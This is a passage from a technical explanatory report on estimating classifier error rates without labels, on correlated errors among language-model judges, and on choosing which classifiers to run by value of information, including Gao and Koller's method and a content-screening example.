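Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the tables when nobody knows the true labels. Their application was patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a rough probability for each item's label, such as the share of votes that each label received. It then alternates between two steps:

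1. Estimate each observer's error table by counting, with every item weighted by its current label probabilities.
2. Recompute the label probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new tables.

No round lowers the likelihood of the observed votes, but the algorithm can converge to a local maximum rather than the global one.

A special case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose two labels are equally common and classifier $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whichever label is correct. Under independence given the label, the correlation between the outputs of classifiers $i$ and $j$ is $c_{ij}=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$, and three classifiers give three such equations, so

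$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the correlations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula for the first classifier and its counterparts for the other two then give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The square root could also be negative, so the method must assume that the classifiers mostly do better than chance. The 1979 algorithm came without a proof that the votes determine the tables in general. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) reviews later work that established conditions under which they do.

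The observers can also be software. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) uses the method to combine trained seizure detectors. In *BayesPath* (2026), a single component classifies several views of a tissue slide, giving one vote per view on which organ the tissue comes from. Without any labels, EM recovered the component's main confusions, such as classifying heart as muscle.

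### An exact copy of a classifier

If the platform unknowingly buys A twice, assuming independence given the label distorts both the posterior and the computed value of the second call. After A's first flag, blocking has an expected loss of 0.471. Under the independence assumption, the copy would clear 43% of these messages, lowering the probability of a violation from 0.529 to 0.12, and flag the rest, raising it to 0.835. The expected loss after the second call would then be 0.359, so the call appears to be worth 0.112, well above its price of 0.05. Its true value is zero, because the copy always repeats the first flag.

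The copy does more damage through the errors it causes than through its wasted fee. A system that chooses myopically among A, its copy and B starts with A and, if A flags the message, calls B, whose net value is slightly higher than the copy's. B clears 161 messages in every thousand, leaving each with a 0.056 probability of being a violation. Under the independence model, the copy is then worth 0.063, again more than its price. The copy flags all 161, the model's probability rises to 0.21, and the system blocks them. Every decision now matches A's first output, so the loss from errors is 0.26, the same as with A alone. Fees bring the total to 0.40 per message, compared with 0.288 without the copy.

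Copies also distort the label-free estimates. Take two copies of a classifier with 80% accuracy and an unrelated classifier with 90%. The copies agree on every item, so their correlation is 1, and each has a correlation of 0.48 with the third classifier. The formula above then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and only 74% for the best classifier. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) make the general point in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that estimators which assume conditionally independent errors fail precisely when models share errors.

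Most pairs of classifiers fall somewhere between being copies of each other and making independent errors. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two classifiers' errors within each label. If the second classifier has the same error rates as A, the value of calling it after A flags an item is $0.112\,(1-\rho)$, because the correlation reduces the number of clearances without changing what a clearance implies about the label. At a price of 0.05, the second call is worth making only if $\rho$ is below 0.55.

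### Independence given the item

Repeated samples from one language model are independent given the item if each call draws its answer afresh. They need not be independent given the label, because some texts mislead the model far more often than others. With $r(D)$ again the probability that the model returns "violation" on text $D$, the covariance of two samples given the label is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2\mid y)=\mathrm{E}\big[r(D)^2\mid y\big]-\mathrm{E}\big[r(D)\mid y\big]^2=\mathrm{Var}\big(r(D)\mid y\big).$$

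This is zero only if the model errs equally often on every item with that label.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the distinction with eight language-model classifiers, calling each 100 times on 20 items from a safety dataset. Correlations between different classifiers' answers lay between −0.10 and 0.15 within an item, but reached 0.69 when the calls were pooled across items. A test rejected joint independence of all eight classifiers on one of the 20 items, which is the rate expected by chance at the 5% level. The pooled calls include items with both labels, so part of the pooled correlation comes from the classifiers being right together. Still, the experiment supports treating separate calls as independent given the text.

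Some models of sequential querying make the stronger assumption. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, treat repeated calls to one model as new evidence with fixed accuracies for each label, and Guo and colleagues extend their framework to repeated calls on the same condition. Under this assumption, enough calls to one model would identify the correct label for any item. But if the model usually misclassifies a text, such as the sarcastic message mentioned earlier, more calls would make the system increasingly confident in the wrong label.

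Disagreement between samples is also evidence that a message is hard. Suppose a language model is right 98% of the time on easy messages, which make up 80% of the messages with each label, and 30% of the time on hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 84.4%. Two samples disagree on about 4% of easy messages but on 42% of hard ones, so after one "violation" and one "acceptable" the probability that the message is hard rises from 0.20 to 0.73. The two verdicts cancel out as evidence about the label, so the probability of a violation stays at its prior of 0.2.

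A third sample would then be right only 48% of the time. With the losses of the screening example, the system would block the message whatever the third sample returned, so one more sample has no value. A model that assumes independence given the label still predicts 84.4% accuracy, which gives the sample a value of 0.52. A system using that model would keep drawing samples from a source that cannot resolve the case, even though a moderator might be able to.

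### Richer models and the data they need

Bayesian classifier combination keeps the error tables but puts a prior distribution on each, so that a few unlucky counts do not produce extreme error rates. *TrueLabel + Confusions* describes a version that pulls each judge's table towards a shared one, which helps when some judges have rated few items. Both versions keep the independence assumption.

To represent dependence, the model can add an interaction term for each pair of classifiers and each label. Nine classifiers have 36 pairs, so the number of parameters rises from 19 to 91. For real-valued scores, Gao and Koller's 2011 method uses a linear-Gaussian model, in which each score is a linear function of others plus noise. Fitting interactions requires labelled items on which both classifiers have run, and items that both get wrong are rare. If A and B err independently, 1,000 labelled messages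 will include about 8 acceptable messages that both wrongly flag and one violation that both miss. A sample of that size gives little evidence about whether their misses overlap.

Pairwise terms can also be insufficient. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose two classifiers each err on half of the items, independently of each other. A third could err exactly when only one of the first two does, or exactly when both or neither do. Every pair has zero correlation in both cases, but all three fail together on none of the items in the first case and on a quarter of them in the second. A system that can only choose among the models' answers is wrong whenever they all fail, so if it underestimates how often that happens,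 it overrates the whole set.

A model with latent difficulty explains shared errors by a hidden property of the item. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add three such properties to the Dawid–Skene model: how difficult an item is, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess. In educational testing, a standard form for the probability that rater $j$ is right about item $i$ is

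$$g_i+(1-g_i)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-d_i(\alpha_j-\beta_i)\big)},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$, $d_i$ and $g_i$ are the three properties of the item. Such a model can be fitted without true labels, but it needs several outputs for each item, and for a new item it learns the difficulty only as the outputs arrive. It also cannot recognise an error that every source makes with confidence, because such an item looks like an easy one.

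A third option is to predict the outputs from the item itself. A neural network can take a numerical summary of the text, together with any outputs so far, and return probabilities for the label and for each remaining classifier's output. Khalaf and colleagues fit a model of this kind with an added hidden item type. This approach needs the most data, because every classifier's output must be recorded on a set of labelled items. On six of their seven tasks, the correlations implied by the fitted model were within 4% of the measured ones on average. On the smallest task, with 1,865 questions, the model recovered 83% to 85% of the measured correlation. Underestimating the correlation in this way would make a system consult a second classifier somewhat too often.

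### Measured correlation among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest early measurement. They used the recorded answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% in the first dataset and 42% in the second, compared with 33% and 12.7% for random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

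A Google model and one from the company Writer resemble the copied classifier. They gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, and a buyer relying on brand names would have counted them as separate sources.

This measure doesn't carry over to tasks with two labels, where two classifiers that are both wrong must agree. The useful quantity there is how often they are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct label. The error correlations between pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean $\bar\phi$ of 0.39. Kohli converts the mean into a number of effective votes,

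$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi},$$

which for $k=9$ judges gives 2.2. However many judges with this average correlation a panel adds, the figure cannot exceed $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The Dawid–Skene method reached 70.7% accuracy, below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote. The questions overrepresent cases on which people disagree, which probably makes the models look worse than they would on routine work. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models amounted to only 2.7 effective votes.

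Kohli also checked whether difficulty could explain the overlap, by simulating judges whose errors were independent once the label and the level of human disagreement were fixed. Human disagreement accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, or 13.5% when the disagreement levels were finer. Language models are evidently also misled by items that people don't find hard, so human disagreement is a poor substitute for a difficulty variable fitted to the models.

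If these correlations held within each label, a second classifier with A's error rates, consulted after A's flag, would be worth 0.068 at Kohli's mean correlation, which is more than its price of 0.05. At 0.60, the correlation of the most correlated pair, it would be worth 0.045, which is less than its price. That pair came from two different companies, Anthropic and Google.

**Does choosing different families help?** Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. They express the rate at which two models both accept a false claim through their separate error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation of their errors:

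$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two classifiers have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of those claims. Using simple classifiers that read models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found average error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, which would raise that 0.5% to 2.9% and 2.2% respectively. But the joint error rate they measured was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher. Differences in accuracy between pairs had a larger effect than the choice of family.

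Chen studied whole pools, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen cases are few, but the 95% confidence interval, from 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above the prediction. The three-classifier illustration showed the same weakness in pairwise models, and Chen found that this weakness grows with the size of the pool.

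Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a lower bound on the rate of shared error. The count misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Calibration and changes in the item population

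A system's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the label applies, so that, for example, the label applies to 30% of the items given a probability of 0.3. Miscalibration can make the computed value of information too high or too low. After A's flag, the correct probability of a violation is 0.529 and B is worth 0.315. If the system overstates the probability as 0.9, even a clearance from B would leave it at 0.32, above the cut-off for blocking. The system therefore computes a value of zero for B and skips the call, although B is worth more than its price of 0.25. After a clearance from A, the correct probability is 0.03 and B is worth 0.095. If the system overstates the probability as 0.10, it computes a value of 0.43 for B and makes the call, although B is worth less than its price.

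Such errors often come from treating the share of votes as a probability. Khalaf and colleagues found that vote shares differed from observed frequencies by an average of 4.8 to 24.6 percentage points, depending on which of their seven tasks was tested. For their fitted model, the average gap was at most 2.1 points on six tasks and 5.2 on the seventh. An average over all items can still hide errors that matter to a policy. The screening system calls B only after a flag, so it especially needs accurate probabilities for flagged messages.

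The forecasts of the next output also need to be calibrated, and checking them requires no labels. In the copied-classifier example, the model predicts that the copy will clear 43% of the messages that A flags. The copy would actually clear none, and the platform would discover the mistake within a few dozen calls. This check cannot show which classifier is right when two disagree.

Changes in the items can invalidate different parts of the model. Suppose the share of violations falls from 20% to 2% while both classifiers keep their error rates. The error tables remain correct, but a system that still uses the old prior keeps calling A on every message and B after every flag. Its total cost falls from 0.288 to about 0.128 per message, so a manager who watches only costs would see an improvement, even though passing every message without calling either classifier would cost 0.10.

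Here the platform could detect the change from A's flag rate, which drops from 34% to 21.4%. If A's error rates are unchanged, the new share of violations is $(0.214-0.2)/0.7=0.02$. But A's flag rate would be the same if violations were still at 20% and A had started flagging only about 4% of acceptable messages. The platform needs labelled messages to tell the two cases apart.

When the mix of items within a label changes, the error tables and the estimates of how errors overlap also become wrong. For example, if more acceptable messages were sarcastic, every classifier that misreads sarcasm would wrongly flag more of them. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that two models both accept. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar datasets and 64% to 66% of the time on unseen ones, where guessing would give 50%.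 A change of format can matter too. When Chen changed graduate-level science questions from multiple-choice to free-response, all the models failed on 12.7% of them, a shared weakness that the multiple-choice format had largely hidden.

Routine logs are a poor basis for updating the model because they contain B's verdict only on messages that A flagged, so the platform cannot use them to tell whether B has become better at catching the violations that A misses. To find out, it has to run every classifier on a random sample of messages, including those it would normally classify after one call, and pay people to label them.

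## Choosing among trained classifiers by their value: Gao and Koller's method

A program that chooses among trained classifiers has to forecast each candidate's output, weigh the expected improvement against the running time, and decide when to stop. In 2011 Gao and Koller specified how to do each step for problems with many classes. They also measured the program's total running time, including the time spent choosing classifiers.

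Gao and Koller's classifiers are support vector machines. Each one draws a boundary between two groups of classes and gives an item a score that shows which side of the boundary it is on and how far away. A feature here is a numerical description computed from the item's data. For every feature, the pool contains one classifier for each pair of classes, one for each class against all the others, and several that separate larger groups. With the 26 letters of the alphabet as classes, there are 325 pairwise classifiers and 26 one-against-the-rest classifiers per feature, plus the group classifiers.

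### The value of a classifier

Let $O$ be the set of classifiers that have already run on the item, $m_O$ their scores, and $M_i$ the still unknown score of another classifier $h_i$. The value of $h_i$ is

$$V(h_i\mid m_O)=\mathbb{E}_{m_i\sim P(M_i\mid m_O)}\Big[U\big(P(Y\mid m_i,m_O)\big)\Big]-\frac{1}{\tau}\,C(h_i\mid O).$$

The reward $U$ measures how good a posterior is, and the expectation averages $U$ over the scores that $h_i$ might return, weighted by their probability given the earlier scores. Gao and Koller tried two rewards, the negative entropy of the label and the negative expected loss of the best answer, and got similar results with both. $C(h_i\mid O)$ is the time needed to run $h_i$ once the classifiers in $O$ have run.

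The constant $\tau$ converts time into reward, so $1/\tau$ plays the same role as the weight $\lambda$ in the language-model system of Khalaf and colleagues. Suppose the program measures time in seconds and every mistake has a loss of 1. At $\tau=25$, a second of computing counts as much as 4 percentage points of error. At $\tau=600$, it counts as much as 0.17 points, so the program will run slow classifiers even for small improvements.

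This definition omits the reward of the current posterior, which the net value of a source includes. In the screening example with $\tau=1$, classifier A has $V=-0.26-0.05=-0.31$ and B has $V=-0.34$, while their net values were 0.49 and 0.46. A still ranks first because the omitted term is the same for every candidate. But the sign of $V$ does not show whether a call is worth making, so the method needs separate stopping rules.

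The cost $C(h_i\mid O)$ excludes the computation of any feature that a classifier in $O$ has already used. In an example from Gao and Koller's slides, two classifiers share a feature that takes 0.3 seconds to compute, and each classifier takes 0.01 seconds to evaluate. Once one of them has run, the time needed to run the other falls from 0.31 to 0.01 seconds, and the program runs it next, ahead of classifiers that need new features.

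### Forecasting the next score

Computing $V$ requires a probability for each score $h_i$ could return. These probabilities come from a mixture with one component per class, $P(M_i\mid m_O,y)$, weighted by the current probability of that class. All classes start with equal probability. Before any classifier has run, each component is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of $h_i$'s scores on the training items of class $y$. Once a classifier has run, each component is linear-Gaussian, with variance $\sigma_y^2$ and mean $\theta_y^{\top}m_O$, a weighted sum of the scores seen so far plus a constant.

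The program finds the coefficients by locally weighted regression on the training items $j$ of class $y$:

$$\hat\theta_y=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\sum_j w_j\big(m_i^{(j)}-\theta^{\top}m_O^{(j)}\big)^2,\qquad w_j=\exp\!\big(-\lVert m_O-m_O^{(j)}\rVert^2/\beta\big).$$

A training item gets a large weight if its earlier scores are similar to the current item's, and almost none if they are very different. The bandwidth $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\gamma$ penalizes large coefficients. The variance $\sigma_y^2$ is the weighted average of the fit's squared errors.

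*Active Learning with Statistical Models* describes locally weighted regression as a memory-based method, because it keeps the training data and goes back to them for every prediction. This suits a pool of several hundred classifiers, which has too many possible subsets to fit a model to each in advance. The program fits models only for the subsets it reaches, but it does so while it is classifying the item.

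The regression also accounts for dependence between classifiers. If a candidate is an exact copy of a classifier that has already run, the fit for every class predicts that the new score will equal the old one, ignoring the penalty on large coefficients. The forecast is then the same for every label, so running the copy cannot change the posterior and is worth nothing. The earlier assumption that classifiers are independent given the label made a second copy of A appear to be worth more than twice its price.

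**Held-out training scores.** A classifier usually separates the items it was trained on better than new ones, and a flexible classifier may separate its training items perfectly. If the model learned from scores on those items, it would overrate every classifier, especially the most overfitted ones. Gao and Koller therefore compute the scores $m_i^{(j)}$ by splitting the training set into ten parts and scoring each part with classifiers trained on the other nine. This gives every training item a score from a classifier that was not trained on it, without requiring a separate labelled set.

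The classifiers that run on new items are trained on all ten parts, so they differ slightly from the versions that produced the scores. Gao and Koller found that the score distributions of the two versions were close enough for the method to work well.

Within each class, the next score is normally distributed. The program approximates the average reward over the possible scores by Gaussian quadrature, which evaluates the reward at a few chosen scores and takes a weighted average. With three points, the scores are the mean, weighted 2/3, and the values 1.73 standard deviations on either side of it, weighted 1/6 each. Gao and Koller found three or five points accurate enough.

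How accurately a few points estimate a classifier's value may depend on the reward. Suppose two equally probable classes have scores with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and any mistake has a loss of 1. The classifier's exact value before costs is 0.34, but the estimate is 0.39 with three points and 0.36 with five. The expected loss has a kink at the score where the best answer changes, and a few points can fail to capture it. The error matters only if it is larger for some candidates than for others, since the program uses the values to rank them.

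After the chosen classifier has run, the program updates the posterior by Bayes' rule and starts the next round.

### When to stop and what to skip

The program stops as soon as either of two tests is met. One compares the posterior before and after the latest score by their relative entropy,

$$D=\sum_y P(y\mid m_O)\,\log\frac{P(y\mid m_O)}{P(y\mid m_i,m_O)},$$

and stops if $D$ is below a threshold, which means that the latest classifier changed almost nothing. The other is a margin test. It stops when the most probable label leads the runner-up by at least a set amount.

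Suppose the margin threshold is 0.9 in the screening example. After A clears a message, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03, so the system answers. After A flags a message, they are 0.53 and 0.47, so the system calls B. With these numbers, the system follows the best plan found earlier. But if B's price rose to 0.40, B would no longer be worth calling after a flag, and the system would still call it because the margin would still be small.

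Neither test uses the losses or the remaining prices. When the probability of a violation is 0.10, passing the message has an expected loss of 0.5, and B would be worth 0.43, more than its original price of 0.25. But the margin is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would treat the message as settled and stop before consulting B. That threshold would suit a task where all mistakes are equally bad, as in both of Gao and Koller's experiments.

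The relative-entropy test can also stop the process too early, because it is based only on the latest score and not on what the remaining classifiers might return. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between the digits 3 and 8, and the best classifier for that pair gives a score close to its boundary. The posterior barely changes, so the program stops with the two digits still about equally likely, even if a classifier built on another feature could have separated them.

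Computation time does affect stopping indirectly when the pool is large. If every informative classifier is too slow for the chosen $\tau$, the classifier with the highest value is a very fast one that adds little information. Its score leaves the posterior almost unchanged, so the relative-entropy test ends the process.

Computing $V$ for every candidate at every step would take too long, so the program prunes in two ways. It omits from the expectation any class whose probability has fallen below a small threshold. For classes below a still smaller threshold, it stops fitting regressions and uses a small constant as the likelihood. A class usually resembles only a few others, so a couple of scores often rule out most of the classes.

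The program also shortens the list of candidates. During training, Gao and Koller rank the classifiers for each class by how much information their scores give about whether an item belongs to that class. When an item arrives, the program considers only the top $L$ classifiers for the currently most probable class. Ranking classifiers by this information summed over all classes, weighted by the classes' probabilities, worked about equally well. The ranking ignores how much computation each classifier takes and which classifiers have already run, so the program can drop a fast classifier that is slightly less informative before computing its value.

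Even with pruning, the regressions take a lot of computation. Gao and Koller calculate that the work for each remaining class grows with the square of its number of training items, so doubling the training data could roughly quadruple the fitting time.

### Four standard datasets

Gao and Koller first tested the method on four datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. Each dataset has a single feature, which the program must compute whichever classifier it starts with. All the classifiers therefore take the same amount of computation, and $\tau$ has no effect on the results.

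Gao and Koller compared their method with voting among all the pairwise classifiers, picking the class with the highest one-against-the-rest score, and two methods that send each item down a fixed branching structure of classifiers.

| Dataset | Classes | Pairwise classifiers | Mean number run | Accuracy gain over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image pixels | 6 | 15 | 4.50 | 0.2% |
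| Handwritten digits | 10 | 45 | 3.22 | none, not the most accurate |
| Spoken vowels | 11 | 55 | 6.15 | 5.2% |
| Printed letters | 26 | 325 | 7.72 | 8.2% |

The number of classifiers run rises much more slowly than the number of pairs of classes. It also depends on how easily the classes separate, since the ten digits needed fewer classifiers than the six kinds of pixel. A version of the program that picked classifiers at random took longer to reach a given accuracy, so choosing them by value helped. One of the branching methods also ran few classifiers, but it lost a good deal of accuracy on vowels and letters.

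Of the 325 pairwise letter classifiers, only 25 were trained on examples of any given letter, and the other 300 must still vote for one of two wrong answers. This may help explain how eight classifiers can beat a vote among all 325. Gao and Koller suggest that the improvement comes from consulting only the most informative classifiers and from combining their scores with a probability model rather than a vote. The experiment does not separate these two causes. That would require running all 325 classifiers and combining their scores with the same model.

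Gao and Koller's method did not save time. On the satellite images, the probability calculations took about 10 milliseconds, while a single linear classifier took less than 1 millisecond. Running every pairwise classifier and counting the votes was faster. Gao and Koller say the method saves computing time only when running the classifiers takes longer than choosing among them.

### Scene recognition

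The second experiment met that condition. It used Scene15, a collection of 4,485 photographs of 15 kinds of scene. Gao and Koller trained on 100 photographs of each kind and tested on the other 2,985. Each of their 184 features took between 0.035 and 13.8 seconds to compute and, used alone, gave an accuracy between 54% and 83%.

| Method | Accuracy | Features computed | Feature time | Time spent choosing | Total time |
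|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 86.40% | 184 | 52.65 s | 0 | 53.07 s |
| Most accurate single descriptor (Object Bank) | 83.38% | 177 | 6.20 s | 0 | 6.22 s |
| Fastest single descriptor (GIST) | 72.70% | 1 | 0.40 s | 0 | 0.40 s |
| Value of classifier, $\tau=25$ | 86.26% | 5.62 | 1.72 s | 0.14 s | 1.87 s |
| Value of classifier, $\tau=100$ | 86.77% | 4.71 | 6.57 s | 0.12 s | 6.70 s |
| Value of classifier, $\tau=600$ | 88.11% | 4.46 | 19.82 s | 0.09 s | 19.95 s |

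At $\tau=25$, the program was nearly as accurate as using all 184 features and ran 28 times as fast. The difference in accuracy was about four photographs out of 2,985, well within chance variation. Choosing classifiers took 7.5% of the running time, which is little given that a single feature can take several seconds to compute.

As $\tau$ rose, the program computed fewer features per photograph because it chose slower ones. The average feature took 0.31 seconds to compute at $\tau=25$, 1.40 seconds at $\tau=100$ and 4.44 seconds at $\tau=600$. At high $\tau$, computing time carried little penalty, so the program could go straight to a slow, accurate feature and classify the photograph with fewer of them.

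Computation times were low partly because of how Gao and Koller divided up the features. Users normally run all 177 object detectors in Object Bank, which takes 6.2 seconds. Gao and Koller treated each detector as a separate feature, taking about 0.035 seconds on average, so the program could run just the one or two detectors that helped distinguish, say, a kitchen from an office.

The 88.11% at $\tau=600$ is about 1.7 points above the result with all features. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, although Gao and Koller give no error bars for these figures. The baseline averages the similarity measures from all 184 features with equal weight, so weak features dilute strong ones, and the difference therefore doesn't mean that discarding evidence helps.

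To check the benefit of choosing features separately for each photograph, Gao and Koller built a second baseline. They kept the 80 most accurate features, which together did about as well as all 184, and added them one at a time in order of increasing computation time, training a new classifier at each stage. The active method was about ten times as fast at the same accuracy. However, this order ignores how informative each feature is, so some of the active method's advantage may come from a better order and not from adapting to the photograph.

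*The Greedy Miser* (Xu, Weinberger and Chapelle, 2012) used the same dataset, also with 184 descriptors. Its method considers how much computation each descriptor needs during training, then computes one fixed set for every photograph. It was about as accurate as a support vector machine using all the descriptors, with about half the computation, a much smaller saving than 28-fold. This suggests that adapting the choice of descriptors to each item helps. However, the set-ups differ, partly because Xu and colleagues trained their support vector machines on only 30% of the training images and kept the rest for learning how to combine the scores.

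### Limits, and which of them later work removed

The reported speeds and accuracies are now dated. The large time saving depended on hand-designed descriptors that took seconds to compute, followed by classifiers that took milliseconds, whereas a modern neural network learns its own features and computes them together. Gao and Koller report accuracy and time but do not compare the program's probabilities with observed frequencies. Their results show that ranking classifiers by the computed values worked better than picking them at random, but not that the values were correct.

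Xu, Kusner and colleagues (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Tree of Classifiers*, object that learning the model at test time adds computation that grows with the training set. They instead learn a tree of classifiers in advance, and each item follows one path through it. A feature shared by several classifiers on a path counts only once toward the path's cost. Choosing a branch takes only a comparison with a threshold, so the work per item no longer depends on the size of the training set, but the program can follow only the paths in the tree.

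*Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) still allows any remaining feature to be chosen at each step, but replaces the regression and the quadrature with neural networks. One network predicts the label from any subset of the features. A second, the value network, predicts how much each additional feature would improve that prediction. Each training step adds a feature, measures how much the first network's loss falls, and uses that decrease as the value network's target. For an optimal predictor, the average decrease is the feature's information gain. A single pass through the value network then gives estimates for all the candidates. The method also allows for features with different acquisition costs, but it still chooses one step at a time.

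The method values each classifier separately, so it undervalues features that take a lot of computation but are shared by several classifiers, as in the earlier example of two classifiers that share one feature. On Scene15, each feature supports 105 pairwise classifiers and 15 that separate one scene from the rest. Raising $\tau$ partly offsets the undervaluation, but it also weakens the penalty on features that aren't worth computing.

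In *Anytime Recognition of Objects and Scenes*, Karayev, Fritz and Darrell (2014) choose which feature to compute next. In their Scene15 system, each action computes a whole feature and returns scores for all 15 scenes. They used 14 features that took 0.3 to 8 seconds each and matched Gao and Koller's results without the object detectors. Their policy scores each action with a linear function learned in advance, so choosing takes little time. The function also estimates the benefit of later actions, so the policy avoids the myopic choices of the 2011 method. However, the designer has to specify a time budget before training.

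Gao and Koller's method uses a linear-Gaussian mixture to describe how scores arise from labels. In *Learning Adaptive Value of Information for Structured Prediction*, Weiss and Taskar argue that such joint models are typically much less accurate than models trained to predict the label directly. Their system learns from experience how much the error tends to fall after each choice, without forecasting the next result. It uses signs such as whether the current answer is self-consistent. They tested it on locating people's elbows and wrists in video, where computing every feature took 16.2 seconds and gave an average error of 44.1%. The learned policy reached the same error in 8.9 seconds and a slightly lower one in 13.5.

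**The uniform prior.** Starting with equal probabilities does little harm on a balanced benchmark, but it can reverse a plan when some labels are more common than others. In the screening example, suppose the system assumes that half of all messages are violations, when the true share is one in five. A and B then tie as the first call. If the system calls A first and A flags the message, it computes a 0.82 probability of a violation. Clearance from B would lower this only to 0.19, still above the cut-off of 1/6, so the system values B at zero and blocks the message. If A clears the message, the system computes a probability of 0.11, values B at 0.48, and calls it. It therefore calls B on exactly the messages where B is not worth its cost, and the total cost is 0.41 per message, compared with 0.288 for the best plan. Using the true label shares as the prior fixes this with no other change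 to the method.

The prior is the same for every photograph, and the program has no information about a particular photograph until a classifier has run, so every photograph also gets the same first classifier. The fitted model of Khalaf and colleagues avoids this because it can predict a message's label from its text before any query. An easy message may need no query, and two harder ones can query different models first.

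Khalaf and colleagues also replace myopic choice with an exact calculation over all the results that could follow. This is feasible because their pools are small and their labels and verdicts are binary. Each classifier is either unused or has returned one of two verdicts, so a pool of $n$ classifiers has $3^n$ possible states. A computer can quickly work through the 6,561 states of eight classifiers. For the 351 letter classifiers, the number of states would have 168 digits even if each classifier returned only yes or no.

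## Reducing uncertainty versus improving the decision

Gao and Koller tried two rewards. Negative entropy leads to information gain, and negative expected loss leads to the value of information. These two measures often give the same ranking of sources, but they can give opposite rankings, and a system that uses the wrong one may spend resources on results that cannot improve its decisions.

### Entropy and information gain

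Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. For a posterior $p$, it is

$$H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

in units called bits. It is zero when one label is certain and largest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels the maximum is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The screening example's prior of 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

The information gain of source $s$ is the expected fall in entropy from consulting it:

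$$\mathrm{IG}(s)=H(p)-\sum_x P_s(x)\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The expected reduction in the label's entropy from an observation is also called the conditional mutual information between the label and the result, given the evidence so far. Its formula is that of the value of information, with the entropy $H$ in place of the risk $R$, so it does not contain the losses.

Classifier A moves the probability of a violation to either 0.53 or 0.03, and these posteriors have entropies of 0.998 and 0.196 bits. The average entropy over A's results is 0.468 bits, so A's information gain is 0.253 bits. B has a higher information gain, 0.492 bits, and also a higher value of information, 0.71 compared with 0.54 for A.

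An observation cannot raise entropy on average, but a particular result can. A's flag raises it from 0.72 bits to almost 1, but lowers the expected loss of the best decision from 0.80 to 0.47. The system would have blocked the message anyway, and the flag strengthens the case for blocking. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argues that a decision-maker should not regret a result that leaves more uncertainty, because the result is evidence that the prior was misleading.

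### DeGroot's general scheme

In 1962 the statistician Morris DeGroot extended entropy and mutual information to arbitrary loss functions, as Xu recounts. His scheme starts with a function $U(p)$ that measures the uncertainty in a posterior. The information in a source is then the expected fall in $U$:

$$\Delta_U(s)=U(p)-\sum_x P_s(x)\,U\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The main requirement is that $U$ is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Since the posteriors average to the prior, concavity ensures that $\Delta_U$ is never negative. Entropy is concave, and so is the expected loss $R$, because at each point it equals the lowest of several straight lines, one for each possible answer.

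An uncertainty measure that is not concave can rise on average after a source is consulted, even if the decision gets no worse. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such measure, min-entropy, as a possible alternative when the goal is to find the single most likely label. Min-entropy is $-\log_2$ of the highest label probability. Suppose there are two labels, and a source moves the probability of one of them from 0.75 to either 0.5 or 1, equally often. The average min-entropy rises from 0.42 to 0.50 bits, although the chance of a wrong answer stays at 25%.

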